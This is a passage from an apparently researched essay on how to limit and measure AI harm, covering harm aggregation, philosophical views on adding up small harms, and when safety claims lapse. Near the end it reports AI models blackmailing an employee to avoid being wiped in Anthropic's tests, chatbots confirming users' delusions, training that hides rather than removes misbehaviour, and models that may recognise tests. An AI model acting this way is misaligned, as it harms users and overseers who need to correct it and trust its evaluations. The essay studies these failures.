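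The one-minute failure wastes an average of 0.006 seconds per interaction. Any plausible limit per interaction would allow it, because a page that loads a tenth of a second late wastes more than 16 times as much time. Such a limit would still allow the failure if use grew a thousandfold and the total time lost reached 190,000 person-years.

A regulator could instead limit the total time each product wastes, for example to 40 person-years a year. The permitted failure rate would then depend on how many people use the product.

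| Interactions a year | Highest permitted rate of the one-minute failure |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 in 48 |
| 10 billion | 1 in 475 |
| 1 trillion | 1 in 47,500 |

A small product that wastes a minute in every fiftieth interaction would pass, while a product 200 times as reliable would fail if it had a trillion interactions. Banning the large product could increase the total time wasted. If its users moved to 100 smaller products with 10 billion interactions each, every one of those products could stay within the limit while together they wasted 4,000 person-years, about 21 times as much as before.

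Any product that sometimes fails will exceed a fixed limit on total harm if enough people use it, and people tend to use good products more. A regulator could let the limit grow in proportion to use, but that would be equivalent to a limit on harm per interaction.

### When only the average matters

A limit per interaction makes most sense when no particular interaction is very important. Christiano defines such situations in *Low stakes alignment* and proposes solving alignment for them first, as an easier part of the problem. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of an AI's decisions, and care only about its average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. The one-minute failure fits this description well, because no single lost minute matters much and the developer of a busy chatbot would see thousands of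 examples a day to train against.

Christiano also states the goal mathematically. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, including its later consequences. Let k be the number of decisions that pass before retraining takes effect, and T the total number of decisions. The AI's results should fall short of those of a comparable aligned system by no more than roughly:

ρ × k × √T

Suppose that each decision can lose at most a minute and that retraining takes effect after 1,000 decisions. Ignoring a constant factor, the permitted loss over a trillion decisions is a billion minutes, or 0.06 seconds per decision. Over 100 trillion decisions, the permitted total is ten times as large, but the average per decision is a tenth as large. The goal becomes stricter per decision as use grows, but the total loss it permits grows without limit. Over the first trillion decisions, it permits ten times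 the loss that the one-minute failure causes.

Decisions that are each low-stakes can still add up to an unsafe situation. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of days of small steps. He thinks AI could still do enormous damage there if things got worse "in a thousand tiny pieces" that people couldn't understand. Retraining corrects only behaviour that a person or an automatic measure recognises as bad.

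### What multiplication leaves out

Multiplying frequency by severity gives the same total however the harm is distributed. Suppose the trillion interactions come from a billion people who each use the chatbot 1,000 times a year. If the one-minute failure strikes at random, about 905 million of them lose nothing, 90 million lose one minute, and perhaps one person loses six. If the failure instead affects only a million people, whose dialect the chatbot misreads one time in ten, each of them loses 100 minutes a year, and the total is still 190 person-years. The overall failure rate also depends on the mix of requests, so it can fall without helping anyone, for example if people who never encounter the failure use the chatbot more.

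Harm can also build up within one person. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and plausible, and none breaks a rule. But over many sessions, the assistant learns which explanations the user accepts and keeps confirming the same story, so the user finds it harder to consider any other. An evaluator who checked each reply separately would find no failures and would estimate the expected harm as zero.

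Even when each step counts as a small failure, adding up the failures can misstate the total harm. Suppose the harm to a person grows with the square of the number of misleading replies they receive. A hundred such replies to one person would then do 100 times as much harm as one to each of 100 people. The order of the replies can matter too, because a good reply may undo the effect of earlier mistakes.

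Li and colleagues present their case as a possibility to investigate and don't claim that conversations with AI generally go this way. They draw on social media research, including a study that found that using social media more was associated with better momentary well-being in some adolescents and worse in others. Cause and effect are hard to separate in such research. Someone who becomes lonelier while using an assistant may be using it because they are lonely, and it may also be making them lonelier.

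The third omission concerns a single model that repeats the same mistake everywhere. Suppose a good candidate applies to ten employers, each of which wrongly rejects one good candidate in ten. If the employers make their mistakes independently, the chance that all ten reject her is one in ten billion. If they all use the same model, they may all reject her because of the same blind spot, and the chance of that can be as high as one in ten. The expected number of wrong rejections is one in both cases, but the shared model is much more likely to leave her without a job.

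In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) extends the idea of build-up to whole societies. She contrasts decisive catastrophes, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with *accumulative* ones. In the latter, smaller disruptions caused by AI interact over time and weaken institutions until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. In her thought experiment, set in 2040, years of manipulation, surveillance, insecure devices and job losses have damaged economies and public trust. A cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents, markets crash, and divided countries fail to respond together.

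If she is right, the severity of a disruption depends on how much damage earlier ones have done, so nobody can calculate the total harm by multiplying a fixed severity by the number of disruptions. Earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, but she answers that today's world is far more interconnected. However, she gives no probability for her scenario and leaves it to other work to locate the critical thresholds. An attack on three continents' power grids would be a disaster by itself, so the scenario is better evidence that earlier damage could make a disaster worse than that trivial harms could cause one. Wasted minutes would contribute to such a collapse only if they weakened something that society depends on.

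### What companies have measured

Two sets of figures from AI companies show that small rates can produce large numbers, and that such numbers are a poor measure of harm. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates what share of ChatGPT users show possible signs of a mental-health crisis or of unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* multiplies these shares by roughly 800 million weekly users.

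| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

These counts of people who show signs of distress or attachment don't establish that ChatGPT harmed anyone. OpenAI points out that distress exists in every society, so some users of any popular product will be in crisis. The counts also don't measure marginal risk, since some of these people might have done worse without the chatbot. The counts themselves are uncertain. OpenAI accepts some false positives to detect more real cases, some users fall into more than one category, and the company expects its estimates to change as its methods improve.

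OpenAI reports that an update to GPT-5 reduced replies that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80% in such conversations. OpenAI doesn't give the rate of these replies in ordinary use, so the reduction, like the closed fraction in Chen and colleagues' experiment, doesn't show how often they still occur. The standard is also somewhat uncertain, because the clinicians who rated replies agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

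Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, come closer to measuring what the AI does. Their study covers 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service, from one week in December 2025, and two of its four authors work at Anthropic. One Claude model removed conversations with no relevance to the study, and a stronger one rated the rest on a scale from "none" to "severe". The ratings covered three ways in which a conversation could lead people away from accurate beliefs or from their own values:

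- *Reality distortion*: the AI confirms a delusion or supplies invented information.
- *Value judgement distortion*: the user leaves moral judgements to the AI.
- *Action distortion*: the user lets the AI make personal decisions or write personal messages.

Severe potential for reality distortion was the most common of the severe problems, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these conversations, Claude agreed with users who believed conspirators were stalking them. This figure measures only the potential for distortion because the researchers usually couldn't see what users did next. They found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of actions that users regretted or that went against their values in 0.018%. Both are probably underestimates, since people rarely return to a chatbot to report the consequences.

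Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. This assumes that the Claude.ai rate applies, although they expect rates to vary substantially between companies. They also warn against treating their rates as precise. An AI rated the conversations, and more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. But it could still rate a conversation as severe that a person would call moderate, and because severe cases are so rare, such errors could distort the estimated rate.

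The study did not follow users from one conversation to the next. At 76,000 a day, there would be about 28 million such conversations in a year, which could involve 28 million people once each or the same 76,000 people every day. If distorted beliefs grow with repetition, the second possibility could be much worse for the people affected. Most conversations in which the AI distorted reality did become more extreme as they went on. At least one of the three types of problem reached a moderate or severe level in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development.

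The same study gives a reason to doubt that retraining will correct these harms, even where each one is small. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Ratings fell below average only when users showed signs of having acted against their values or judgement, often with regret. Users who had adopted false beliefs still tended to approve. The researchers also tested a preference model, which scores replies during training, on 360 prompts designed to bring out the problem. Choosing the replies it scored highest did not much change how common harmful ones were.

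A commenter on Christiano's post later argued that existing techniques were good enough to "declare victory" on the low-stakes problem. This may be fair for failures that annoy users, such as the wasted minute, because users' complaints help correct them in training, but it is much less convincing for failures that users enjoy.

### Alternatives to a single limit

A regulator has options besides a limit per interaction and a ban on popular products. The table applies four other rules to the one-minute failure, using invented limits and the same billion users.

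| Rule | Invented limit | Result when the failure strikes at random |
|---|---|---|
| Limit per person | No user should expect to lose more than an hour a year | Passes, because each user expects to lose six seconds |
| Separate limits for each severity class | Trivial failures may happen up to once in 1,000 interactions, while deaths have their own limit | Passes, at a tenth of the permitted rate |
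| Net harm after benefits | The product must save more time than it wastes | Passes if an average interaction saves more than 0.006 seconds |
| Total that triggers a review | 40 person-years a year | Triggers a review after about 77 days, while the product stays available |

A *limit per person* doesn't become stricter as a product gains users, and it can detect harm that falls on a few people. If the same failure affected only the million speakers of a misread dialect, each would lose 100 minutes and the product would exceed the limit. The limit can also cover harm that builds up, if someone follows users over time. But following users means linking their conversations, which puts their privacy at risk, and privacy restrictions are why Sharma and colleagues studied single conversations. For deaths, a limit per person needs to be combined with a limit on the total, as HSE's bands of individual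 risk would.

*Separate limits for each severity class* remove the need to choose a value for w, since nobody has to convert minutes into lives. Ziosi and colleagues give the example "no single failure shall cause loss of life", a safety goal that covers only the gravest class. However, a failure that is usually trivial may sometimes have serious consequences. Suppose one in a million of the lost minutes delays somebody who needs emergency help. That would be 100 people over a trillion interactions, and if a tenth of them died, they would lose 400 years of life in total, more than all the wasted minutes together. A regulator should therefore classify a failure by its consequences, and count these deaths under the limit for deaths even though the same fault usually wastes only a minute.

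*Net harm* is the only one of the four rules that counts a product's benefits. If an average interaction saves ten seconds, a trillion of them save about 317,000 person-years, and the 190 lost years hardly matter. That is a good reason to allow the chatbot, but a $1 million repair would still be worth making, because the failure wastes $25 million worth of time at $15 an hour. The rule can also hide harm to a minority, because the time a programmer saves does not compensate someone whose delusion the chatbot confirmed. A regulator could require a separate calculation for vulnerable users, although the developer would probably have to supply most of the data.

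A *total that triggers a review* suits harms whose importance is hard to judge in advance. Kasirzadeh proposes something similar for accumulative risk. In her proposal, a network of bodies would monitor different sectors, share their findings and watch for combined damage approaching a critical level, as financial regulators do. She admits that such monitoring needs a lot of development. A trigger for ordinary products would be easier to build. It would keep separate totals for lost time, money and deaths, so it wouldn't need a common unit. If the regulator set a total too low, the result would be an unnecessary review rather than the loss of a useful product.

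However, any very popular product would trigger reviews repeatedly, and the reviews could become a formality. To prevent this, reviewers would need access to the data and the power to order repairs. For the one-minute failure, they would check who loses the time, whether any delays are dangerous, and what a repair would cost. If the losses were spread evenly, no delay was dangerous, and every repair cost more than it saved, reviewers could reasonably accept a loss of 190 person-years a year. If the same total loss fell on a million people whose dialect the chatbot misreads, reviewers would have good reason to order a repair.

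## Whether many trivial harms can outweigh a grave one

If a chatbot wastes a minute of each user's time, and it has enough users, the total can exceed the time that one death takes away. Some philosophers deny that this total shows which harm is worse, because nobody experiences it. Each user loses only a minute, while the person who dies loses the rest of their life. Whether it makes sense to limit total expected harm therefore depends partly on whether it is valid to add up different people's harms and compare the total with another harm, which is called *aggregation*.

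Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, uses two choices to distinguish the main positions. In the first, a rescuer can save either one person from death or a larger number from paralysis. In the second, the larger group faces only mild headaches. Supporters of full aggregation would help the larger group in both cases, if it was large enough. Opponents of aggregation would always save the one life. Supporters of limited aggregation think that enough cases of paralysis can outweigh a death, but that no number of headaches can.

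*Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (Voorhoeve, 2015) reports an online survey that put similar choices to 532 people, mostly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list. About 64% gave answers that fit limited aggregation, 31% would save the one life in both cases, and 4% accepted full aggregation. The sample doesn't represent the public, or perhaps even philosophers. Full aggregation was the least popular of the three views, but there is an argument for it that defenders of the other two find hard to answer.

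### The argument by small steps

Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, imagines a vast number of people whose minor headaches will last another hour unless somebody kills an innocent person. He argues that consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, should accept that some finite number of headaches would justify the killing.

Norcross reaches this conclusion in small steps. A mild ankle sprain may be worse than a mild headache, but hardly anyone would say that one sprain is worse than headaches for billions of people. Enough headaches can therefore outweigh a sprain. Likewise, enough sprains can outweigh a broken ankle, and so on through worse injuries, until enough severe mutilations outweigh a death. Norcross then assumes that "worse than" is *transitive*, meaning that if the headaches are worse than the sprains, and the sprains are worse than the broken ankle, then the headaches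 are worse than the broken ankle. It follows that some number of headaches is worse than a death.

Norcross's argument shows only that some number of headaches outweighs a death. Suppose ten steps separate a headache from a death. If it takes ten cases of each harm to outweigh one case of the next, ten billion headaches outweigh a death, which is slightly more than one for every person alive. If it takes a thousand cases at each step, the number is 10³⁰, and no product will ever cause that many headaches. Someone could accept the argument and still rank one death above all the headaches any real product will cause.

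A critic who wants to keep transitivity has to reject one of the steps, and so accept that some harm is worse than any number of cases of a slightly lesser harm. Norcross thinks death is the most likely candidate, but he doubts that anyone seriously believes one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe. Dorsey (2009) defends a view of this kind in *Headaches, lives and value*, arguing from an account of human well-being that no number of headaches can outweigh the loss of a good life.

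In *Torture vs. Dust Specks* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, poses a choice between torturing one person horribly for 50 years and putting a speck of dust into the eyes of 3^^^3 people. That number is a tower of powers, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, containing about 7.6 trillion threes. It is so large that if a speck is bad at all, and each one is as bad as the last, the specks are worse than the torture. Bentham's Bulldog defends the view that they are worse in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture* (2026). People who would rather allow the specks can reply that the total badness of specks has a ceiling, however many there are. But then a speck in the last person's eye must matter far less than one in the first person's, although it feels the same.

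### Temkin's series of pains

The philosopher Larry Temkin argued in 1996 that "worse than" may not be transitive. His argument, which Norcross sets out and answers, compares very long lives. Life A includes two years of excruciating torture, life B four years of slightly milder torture, life C eight years of something milder still, and so on down to life Y, which has nothing worse than a mildly annoying hangnail. Each life seems worse than the one before it, because the pain is only a little less intense and lasts twice as long. Yet most people would choose Y over A. Temkin concludes that each life may be worse than the one before it without Y being worse than A.

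After 24 doublings, the hangnail in life Y lasts more than 32 million years. Norcross calculates that two years of torture in such a life are equivalent to 2.6 minutes in a life of eighty years, and he doesn't trust anyone's intuitions about lives of that length, including his own. He also criticises Temkin's explanation for preferring Y. Temkin suggests that two years of torture might score 7 for badness on a scale of 0 to 10, while a hangnail could never score more than 1, however long it lasted. But if each life is worse than the one before, its score should be higher too, so the scores would have to rise from 7 at every step and still finish at 1 or below.

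Temkin could drop the scores and deny that badness fits on a single scale, but then some choices would have no best answer. Norcross describes a trolley driver who can kill one person, break a million people's legs or give ten billion people a mild headache. Suppose the driver believes that the broken legs are worse than the death, the headaches are worse than the broken legs, and the death is worse than the headaches. Whatever he chooses, another option is better. A developer who held these beliefs and could afford to prevent only one of the three harms could not say which was most urgent.

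### The man in the transmitter room

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) contains the best-known case against adding up small harms. Equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station. His hand is crushed, and he is getting extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would mean turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that has an hour left. His injury won't get worse if he waits, but the shocks will continue. Scanlon thinks the station should rescue him at once, whether a million or a hundred million people are watching.

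Under Scanlon's contractualism, people must be able to justify their conduct to each person it affects. Each viewer can object to missing fifteen minutes of football, and Jones can object to an hour of agony. Viewers can't combine their objections, because no viewer misses more than fifteen minutes. If the station compares Jones's objection with each viewer's in turn, his is always stronger.

Comparing harms only in pairs protects Jones, but it has an unattractive result when the harms are closer in size. Death is worse than paralysis, so a rescuer who never added harms together would save one person from death even if a million others became paralysed. In a passage that Tomlin quotes, Scanlon suggests a less strict view, on which numbers should count when the lesser harm is serious enough to be morally "relevant" to the greater one.

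### Counting only the relevant claims

Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, turned this suggestion into a rule, which he calls Aggregate Relevant Claims. He later restated it as follows:

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help.
2. Claims compete if it is impossible to satisfy them all.
3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain from help, and the worse off they would be without it.
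4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it.
5. The right option satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

Invented numbers can illustrate Voorhoeve's rule, though he doesn't assign any to claims himself. Suppose a claim to avoid death has a strength of 100, paralysis 40, a sprained finger 0.05 and a headache 0.01, and a claim is relevant if it is at least a tenth as strong as its strongest competitor. Three cases of paralysis then outweigh a death, because their total strength is 120. A hundred million headaches have a total strength of a million, but they don't count against a death because each one is too weak to be relevant. Headaches are relevant against one sprained finger, and six of them outweigh it.

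Voorhoeve tests whether a weaker claim is relevant to a stronger one by imagining being the person with the weaker claim and asking whether morality would allow that person to put their own claim first. Someone about to become paraplegic may use their only medicine on themselves even if it could save a stranger's life, so paraplegia is relevant to death. A headache is not, because someone may not use the medicine to prevent their own headache when it could save the stranger.

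Voorhoeve finds some support for his view in the public outrage at a 1990 recommendation by officials in Oregon. On grounds of cost-effectiveness, they recommended that a public health programme for the poor put capping teeth ahead of treating terminal appendicitis. Critics answer that health systems everywhere spend money on minor ailments and few people object. Voorhoeve replies that a minor ailment can become dangerous, so treating colds prevents some fatal lung infections. He adds that people may pay more towards a system that also treats their minor problems, in which case treating those problems takes no money from anybody who is dying.

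### Inconsistent choices

The rule can make a choice between two options depend on a third that nobody will take. Suppose a thousand cases of paraplegia outweigh one death, and a billion severed fingers outweigh a thousand cases of paraplegia, but losing a finger is not relevant to death. Under the rule, a rescuer who can prevent either the paraplegia or the lost fingers should save the fingers. If the rescuer then discovers that they could save a dying person instead, the fingers no longer count, and the rescuer should prevent the paraplegia, even though the dying person is not saved in either case.

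Voorhoeve compares this to a promise. Suppose you have a spare room but would rather live alone, which you are entitled to do. Then a friend whom you promised to put up asks to stay. You can't break the promise just to keep your privacy, but you may give the room to an asylum seeker who needs it much more. Because of the promise, you can no longer keep the room empty, even if your friend isn't the one who gets it. Similarly, Voorhoeve thinks it would be disrespectful to let someone die to save other people's fingers, but not to prevent a thousand cases of paraplegia.

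Tomlin finds this sort of reply convincing, but he raises a harder case. A lifeboat can reach either Group A, with 100 people facing mild impairment, or Group B, with ten people facing severe impairment. Mild impairment is relevant to severe impairment but not to death, and the rule favours Group A. The crew sets off, then learns that Group A also includes a dying person. If the strongest claim anywhere sets the standard for relevance, the 100 mild impairments no longer count. The choice is now between one death and ten severe impairments. The ten outweigh the one, so the crew has to turn round, which means that adding a dying person to Group A has made it less worth saving.

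The crew could compare each claim only with the claims of the other group. This keeps the boat on course but creates a different problem. Suppose Group A has one dying person and Group B has ten people facing severe impairment, whose combined claims are only just stronger. If one person facing a mild impairment is added to A and a billion are added to B, the one in A counts because the strongest claim in B is a severe impairment. The billion in B don't count because they are compared with a death. The single extra claim could tip the decision to A.

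Tomlin's cases are closer to real safety decisions than the original pair, because most failures harm different people to different degrees. A developer following the lifeboat's first rule could drop a repair after learning that it would also save a life. Mann defends limited aggregation against Tomlin's objections in *The relevance view* and develops that defence in a thesis (Mann, 2026), so the dispute is still open.

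### Small risks of death

Almost everyone accepts some risk of death for convenience. At the American rate of road deaths, a ten-mile drive to buy painkillers has roughly a one in eight million chance of killing somebody. People make such trips because the risk is tiny, they usually get the benefit themselves, and avoiding every risk of that size would make ordinary life impossible.

Norcross uses driving to defend full aggregation, the view that enough trivial harms can outweigh a grave one. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour in the US would very probably save many lives each year, and the main drawback would be inconvenience. Most people nevertheless don't think the government is obliged to impose it. If they are right, he argues, many small conveniences can outweigh some deaths, and they should be less shocked by the claim that enough headaches can outweigh a death.

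He examines several possible differences between the two cases. Nobody knows in advance who will die because of a higher speed limit, but a governor who bombed a city without knowing who was in it would still have killed the people there. Drivers choose to run the risk, but children and people who die from air pollution don't. The government lets people die instead of killing them, but most people would also think it wrong to let a baby drown in order to deliver a headache cure. Each answer is fairly strong alone, but a critic could reply that the differences matter in combination, since most road users benefit from the roads and choose to use them.

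*Great harms from small benefits grow* (Norcross, 1998) gives a second argument, which uses explicit odds. If five million people each run a one in a million risk of dying, five of them will die on average, so one certain death is better than all those risks. Each of the five million would probably prefer the risk to a day with a moderate headache. If so, the risks are better than five million headaches, and one death is therefore better than five million headaches too.

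The doubtful step is inferring what is better overall from what each person prefers. Each person compares a headache with a tiny chance of dying, but at least one death among the five million is nearly certain, since the chance that nobody dies is only about 0.7%. Opponents of aggregation can accept the risk on behalf of each person without accepting that headaches outweigh an actual death. They then have to explain why each person's risk should count rather than the near certainty that somebody will die.

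### Prospects beforehand and outcomes afterwards

In "Contractualism and Social Risk" (2015), Johann Frick argues that a risky policy must be justifiable to each person in light of that person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. This is the *ex ante* view. On the rival *ex post* view, the policy must be justifiable to the people who actually come to harm.

In one of Frick's examples, a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but leave each child with a paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of complete protection and a 0.1% chance of none, so about 1,000 would die. If that small risk is better for a child than certain paralysis, the second vaccine offers every child better prospects, and Frick considers it justified. On the ex post view, which compares people's complaints by how they actually end up, each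 child who dies has a far stronger complaint than any child with a paralysed leg, so doctors should use the first vaccine.

Suppose instead that doctors knew which 1,000 children the second vaccine would fail. The death toll would be the same, but those children would face certain death and could reasonably object. Under the ex ante view, whether a risk is acceptable therefore depends heavily on what people know. If a medical chatbot causes one death per million users, the average user may accept the risk. But if all the deaths occur among people with a kidney disease that affects one user in 10,000, their risk is one in 100. Steuwer defends a version of contractualism that discounts complaints only by objective risk, which would presumably stop a developer from discounting the kidney patients' complaints because it didn't know about their higher risk.

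A decision-maker who compares each person's prospects separately can also overlook a large number of deaths. Suppose a safety budget can either save one identified person from losing a hand or remove a one in 100,000 risk of death from each of a million people. Removing the risk would prevent about ten deaths. But if the budget-holder compares people one at a time, a certain lost hand is worse than any one person's tiny risk. According to Tomlin, the philosopher Michael Otsuka thinks that many low risks of death should not add up against a certain serious harm to one person. A regulator who followed this reasoning would allow about nine more people to be harmed, and much more gravely, than if they had removed the risk.

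The ex ante view is therefore a good defence of driving and vaccines, where the same people share the risks and the benefits, but a poor guide to spending a safety budget. Voorhoeve's rule can't settle the matter because he applies it only to decisions with certain results. If his followers judge claims ex post, convenience can't count against the deaths it causes, and they would have to support much lower speed limits. If they judge ex ante, they have to decide how small a risk of death must be before a saved minute can count against it.

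### Harms too small to notice

In all these cases, the victims notice their headaches. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes harms that are each too small to notice. In one example, a thousand torturers used to have one victim each. Every day, each torturer turned a switch a thousand times. No single turn made a perceptible difference, but the victim ended the day in severe pain. Now each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once for each of the thousand victims. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse.

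Parfit thinks the harmless torturers, as he calls them, plainly act wrongly. He argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it has no perceptible effect by itself. Adding up the harms can also lead to this verdict. If a thousand turns of the switch produce one severe pain, each turn accounts for a thousandth of it on average. A torturer who turns the switch once for each of a thousand people therefore causes as much pain as one who used to torture a single victim all day.

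The arithmetic assumes that imperceptible changes are real changes. Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer challenges this assumption. A man wears a torture device with settings from 0 to 1,000, and at each one he can take $10,000 to move up by one. He never feels a difference between neighbouring settings, so he always accepts, but at 1,000 he would gladly return all the money to be back at 0. Norcross answers that some steps must make a difference, whether or not the man can feel it, because he is screaming at 1,000 but not at 0. The man could also compare each setting with 0 instead of with its neighbour, and at some point he would no longer say that the two felt the same.

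Opponents of aggregation have more difficulty with the harmless torturers. No torturer does noticeable harm to any one victim, so judging each act by the individual complaints against it would excuse them all. Opponents can avoid this result by judging the torturers' policy as a whole, since each victim has a strong complaint against that. When harm builds up in one person over many conversations, a safety evaluator must also choose whether to judge the conversations separately or together.

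### Ignoring very small risks and harms

The *de minimis principle* permits people to disregard any risk or harm below some small size, such as a one in a million chance of death. Its appeal is largely practical. Nobody has time to consider every remote possibility, and someone who tried could spend a fortune on absurd scenarios while neglecting common accidents. The principle also gives a developer a point at which to stop.

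A de minimis rule for harms differs from Voorhoeve's rule because its cut-off is absolute. A headache below the cut-off never counts, even when preventing it would require no sacrifice. Under Voorhoeve's rule, a headache that counts for nothing against a death still counts fully against another headache.

Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson argue in "Against the De Minimis Principle" (2020) that a rule for ignoring small probabilities can lead people to ignore even a certain death, depending on how they divide up the possible events. Suppose somebody will certainly die within a year and is equally likely to die at any second of it. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the chance of death in any given second is about one in 31.5 million. With a cut-off of one in a million, a person who looked at each second separately would ignore the risk in every second, and so would ignore a death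 that is certain to happen.

The obvious remedy is to consider the risk of death over the whole year rather than each second, but someone must then decide which other risks to include, since enough negligible risks will together exceed any cut-off. Lundgren and Stefánsson conclude that the principle either tells people to ignore risks they shouldn't or is unusable by ordinary people with limited time and information. People would save no effort by neglecting tiny risks if they first had to gather them all.

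This is a serious objection to the principle as a general theory of choice, but a somewhat weaker one to a cut-off that a regulator fixes for a particular purpose. A regulator could decide in advance to apply the cut-off to one person's total risk of death from one product over a year. That choice would be partly arbitrary, but it would prevent a developer from passing by splitting one failure into a hundred rarer types. Like HSE's bands of individual risk, however, the cut-off would not limit the total number of deaths.

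### What follows for a limit on total expected harm

Cost-benefit methods already assume full aggregation when they put a price on both lost time and deaths. The table shows what each view implies for a limit that adds trivial and grave harms together.

| View | Can enough trivial harms outweigh a death? | Implication for a limit on total expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Full aggregation (Norcross) | Yes | The limit makes sense, provided the severity figures are right. |
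| Non-transitive "worse than" (Temkin) | No, even if every small step seems to lead there | A single total can rank harms wrongly when their severity differs greatly. |
| No aggregation, judged by outcomes | No | The total is the wrong thing to limit. The strongest complaint of any person who comes to harm decides. |
| No aggregation, judged by prospects (Frick) | No, but each person may accept a tiny risk of death for convenience | The limit should apply to each person's expected harm. A low total is not enough if a few people bear most of the risk. |
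| Limited aggregation (Voorhoeve) | No, though enough serious injuries can | Trivial harms need a separate total, because they may not count against deaths. |
| De minimis principle | No, if each one is below the cut-off | The total leaves out everything below the cut-off, so it depends on how someone divides up the events. |

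## How a claim of solution is tested, and when it lapses

A developer may declare a problem solved after showing that its model stays below a limit the developer chose. That declaration can be true at the time and false a year later, sometimes without any change to the model.

### How a true claim becomes false

A claim of solution may lapse when people start using the model for something new. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic's safety training for its Claude 4 models, released in 2025, consisted almost entirely of chat conversations. That worked well enough while people mainly chatted with the models. When the models acted as agents, reading email and operating software by themselves, tests found behaviour that the chat training had not prevented.

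Growth in use can also break a limit on total harm, even if the failure rate stays the same.

Attackers keep working after the developer has finished testing, and published defences have failed against attackers who adapted to them. A claim about misuse therefore goes out of date even if the model and its honest users stay the same.

A more capable successor can do more damage with the same failure. Kutasov and colleagues say that today's models are not yet capable enough for a tendency to blackmail people to be catastrophic. If a later model blackmailed people just as rarely but controlled a power grid, the expected harm would be far higher.

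Corrections may also lose their effect. An essay from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI under control, points out that developers can only remove the misaligned agents they detect. Undetected ones stay in use, so they make up a larger share of the remaining agents after many rounds of correction. If that is right, the measured rate of misalignment could keep falling while the true rate rises. A model that learns to recognise tests could produce the same misleading trend.

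### Zero on the blackmail test

Agentic misalignment is Anthropic's term for harmful acts by an AI agent in pursuit of a goal. In the best-known test, an agent reads a fictional company's email and learns that an employee is about to wipe the agent and is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless he stopped. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a companion to the study by Kutasov and colleagues, reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time. The researchers had deliberately closed off the ethical ways of reaching the goal. When Anthropic published *Agentic misalignment* in June 2025, it knew of no such case outside tests.

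In January 2026 Jan Leike wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that agentic misalignment "went to essentially 0" with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had stayed there. The main tests behind such figures cover blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime. Leike also relies on automated auditing, a broader measure in which one AI model tries to provoke misbehaviour and another judges the result. He considers it very imperfect, but the best measure available.

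How Anthropic reached a failure rate of zero affects how strongly that result supports a claim of solution. Its researchers began by generating tens of thousands of scenarios that resembled the tests. In experiments on Sonnet 4, training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining the harmful option cut the average failure rate only from 22% to 15%. Training on examples in which the assistant also gave ethical reasons cut it to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples cut it to about 1%.

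But this training did not reduce misbehaviour in the broader audits. Kutasov and colleagues call it risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. They report that Anthropic trained only two released models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, on these lookalike scenarios. Leike's series of zeros therefore starts with a model that had been trained on scenarios resembling the test. In unfamiliar situations, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than its successor, Opus 4.5.

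The 0% scores from Opus 4.5 onwards are better evidence, because Anthropic trained these models with material that looks much less like the test, such as conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. In the Sonnet 4 experiments, 3 million tokens of such advice worked as well on the test as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling it, and the resulting model also did better in a wider audit. Still, Kutasov and colleagues say that a score of 0% on the current tests does not rule out harmful acts in other situations. The training data of models trained since June 2025 may also include descriptions of the blackmail test, which Sonnet 4's could not have.

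Leike limits his claim to what the tests support. He thinks alignment is still in an easy phase because people can read and understand what today's models do. Once they can't, he expects the work to feel like raising a score on a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust. He also reports that much effort in 2025 led to little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", whose answers can't be scored reliably.

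Like the OpenAI team he once helped to lead, Leike wants an automated researcher to work out how to align superintelligence. He thinks people could still check its work because they would understand it. A commenter on his post objects that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, whereas thousands of copies of one model would tend to make the same ones. Those mistakes would occur in every small judgement, not only in a few steps that a person could check.

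### Failures the test did not cover

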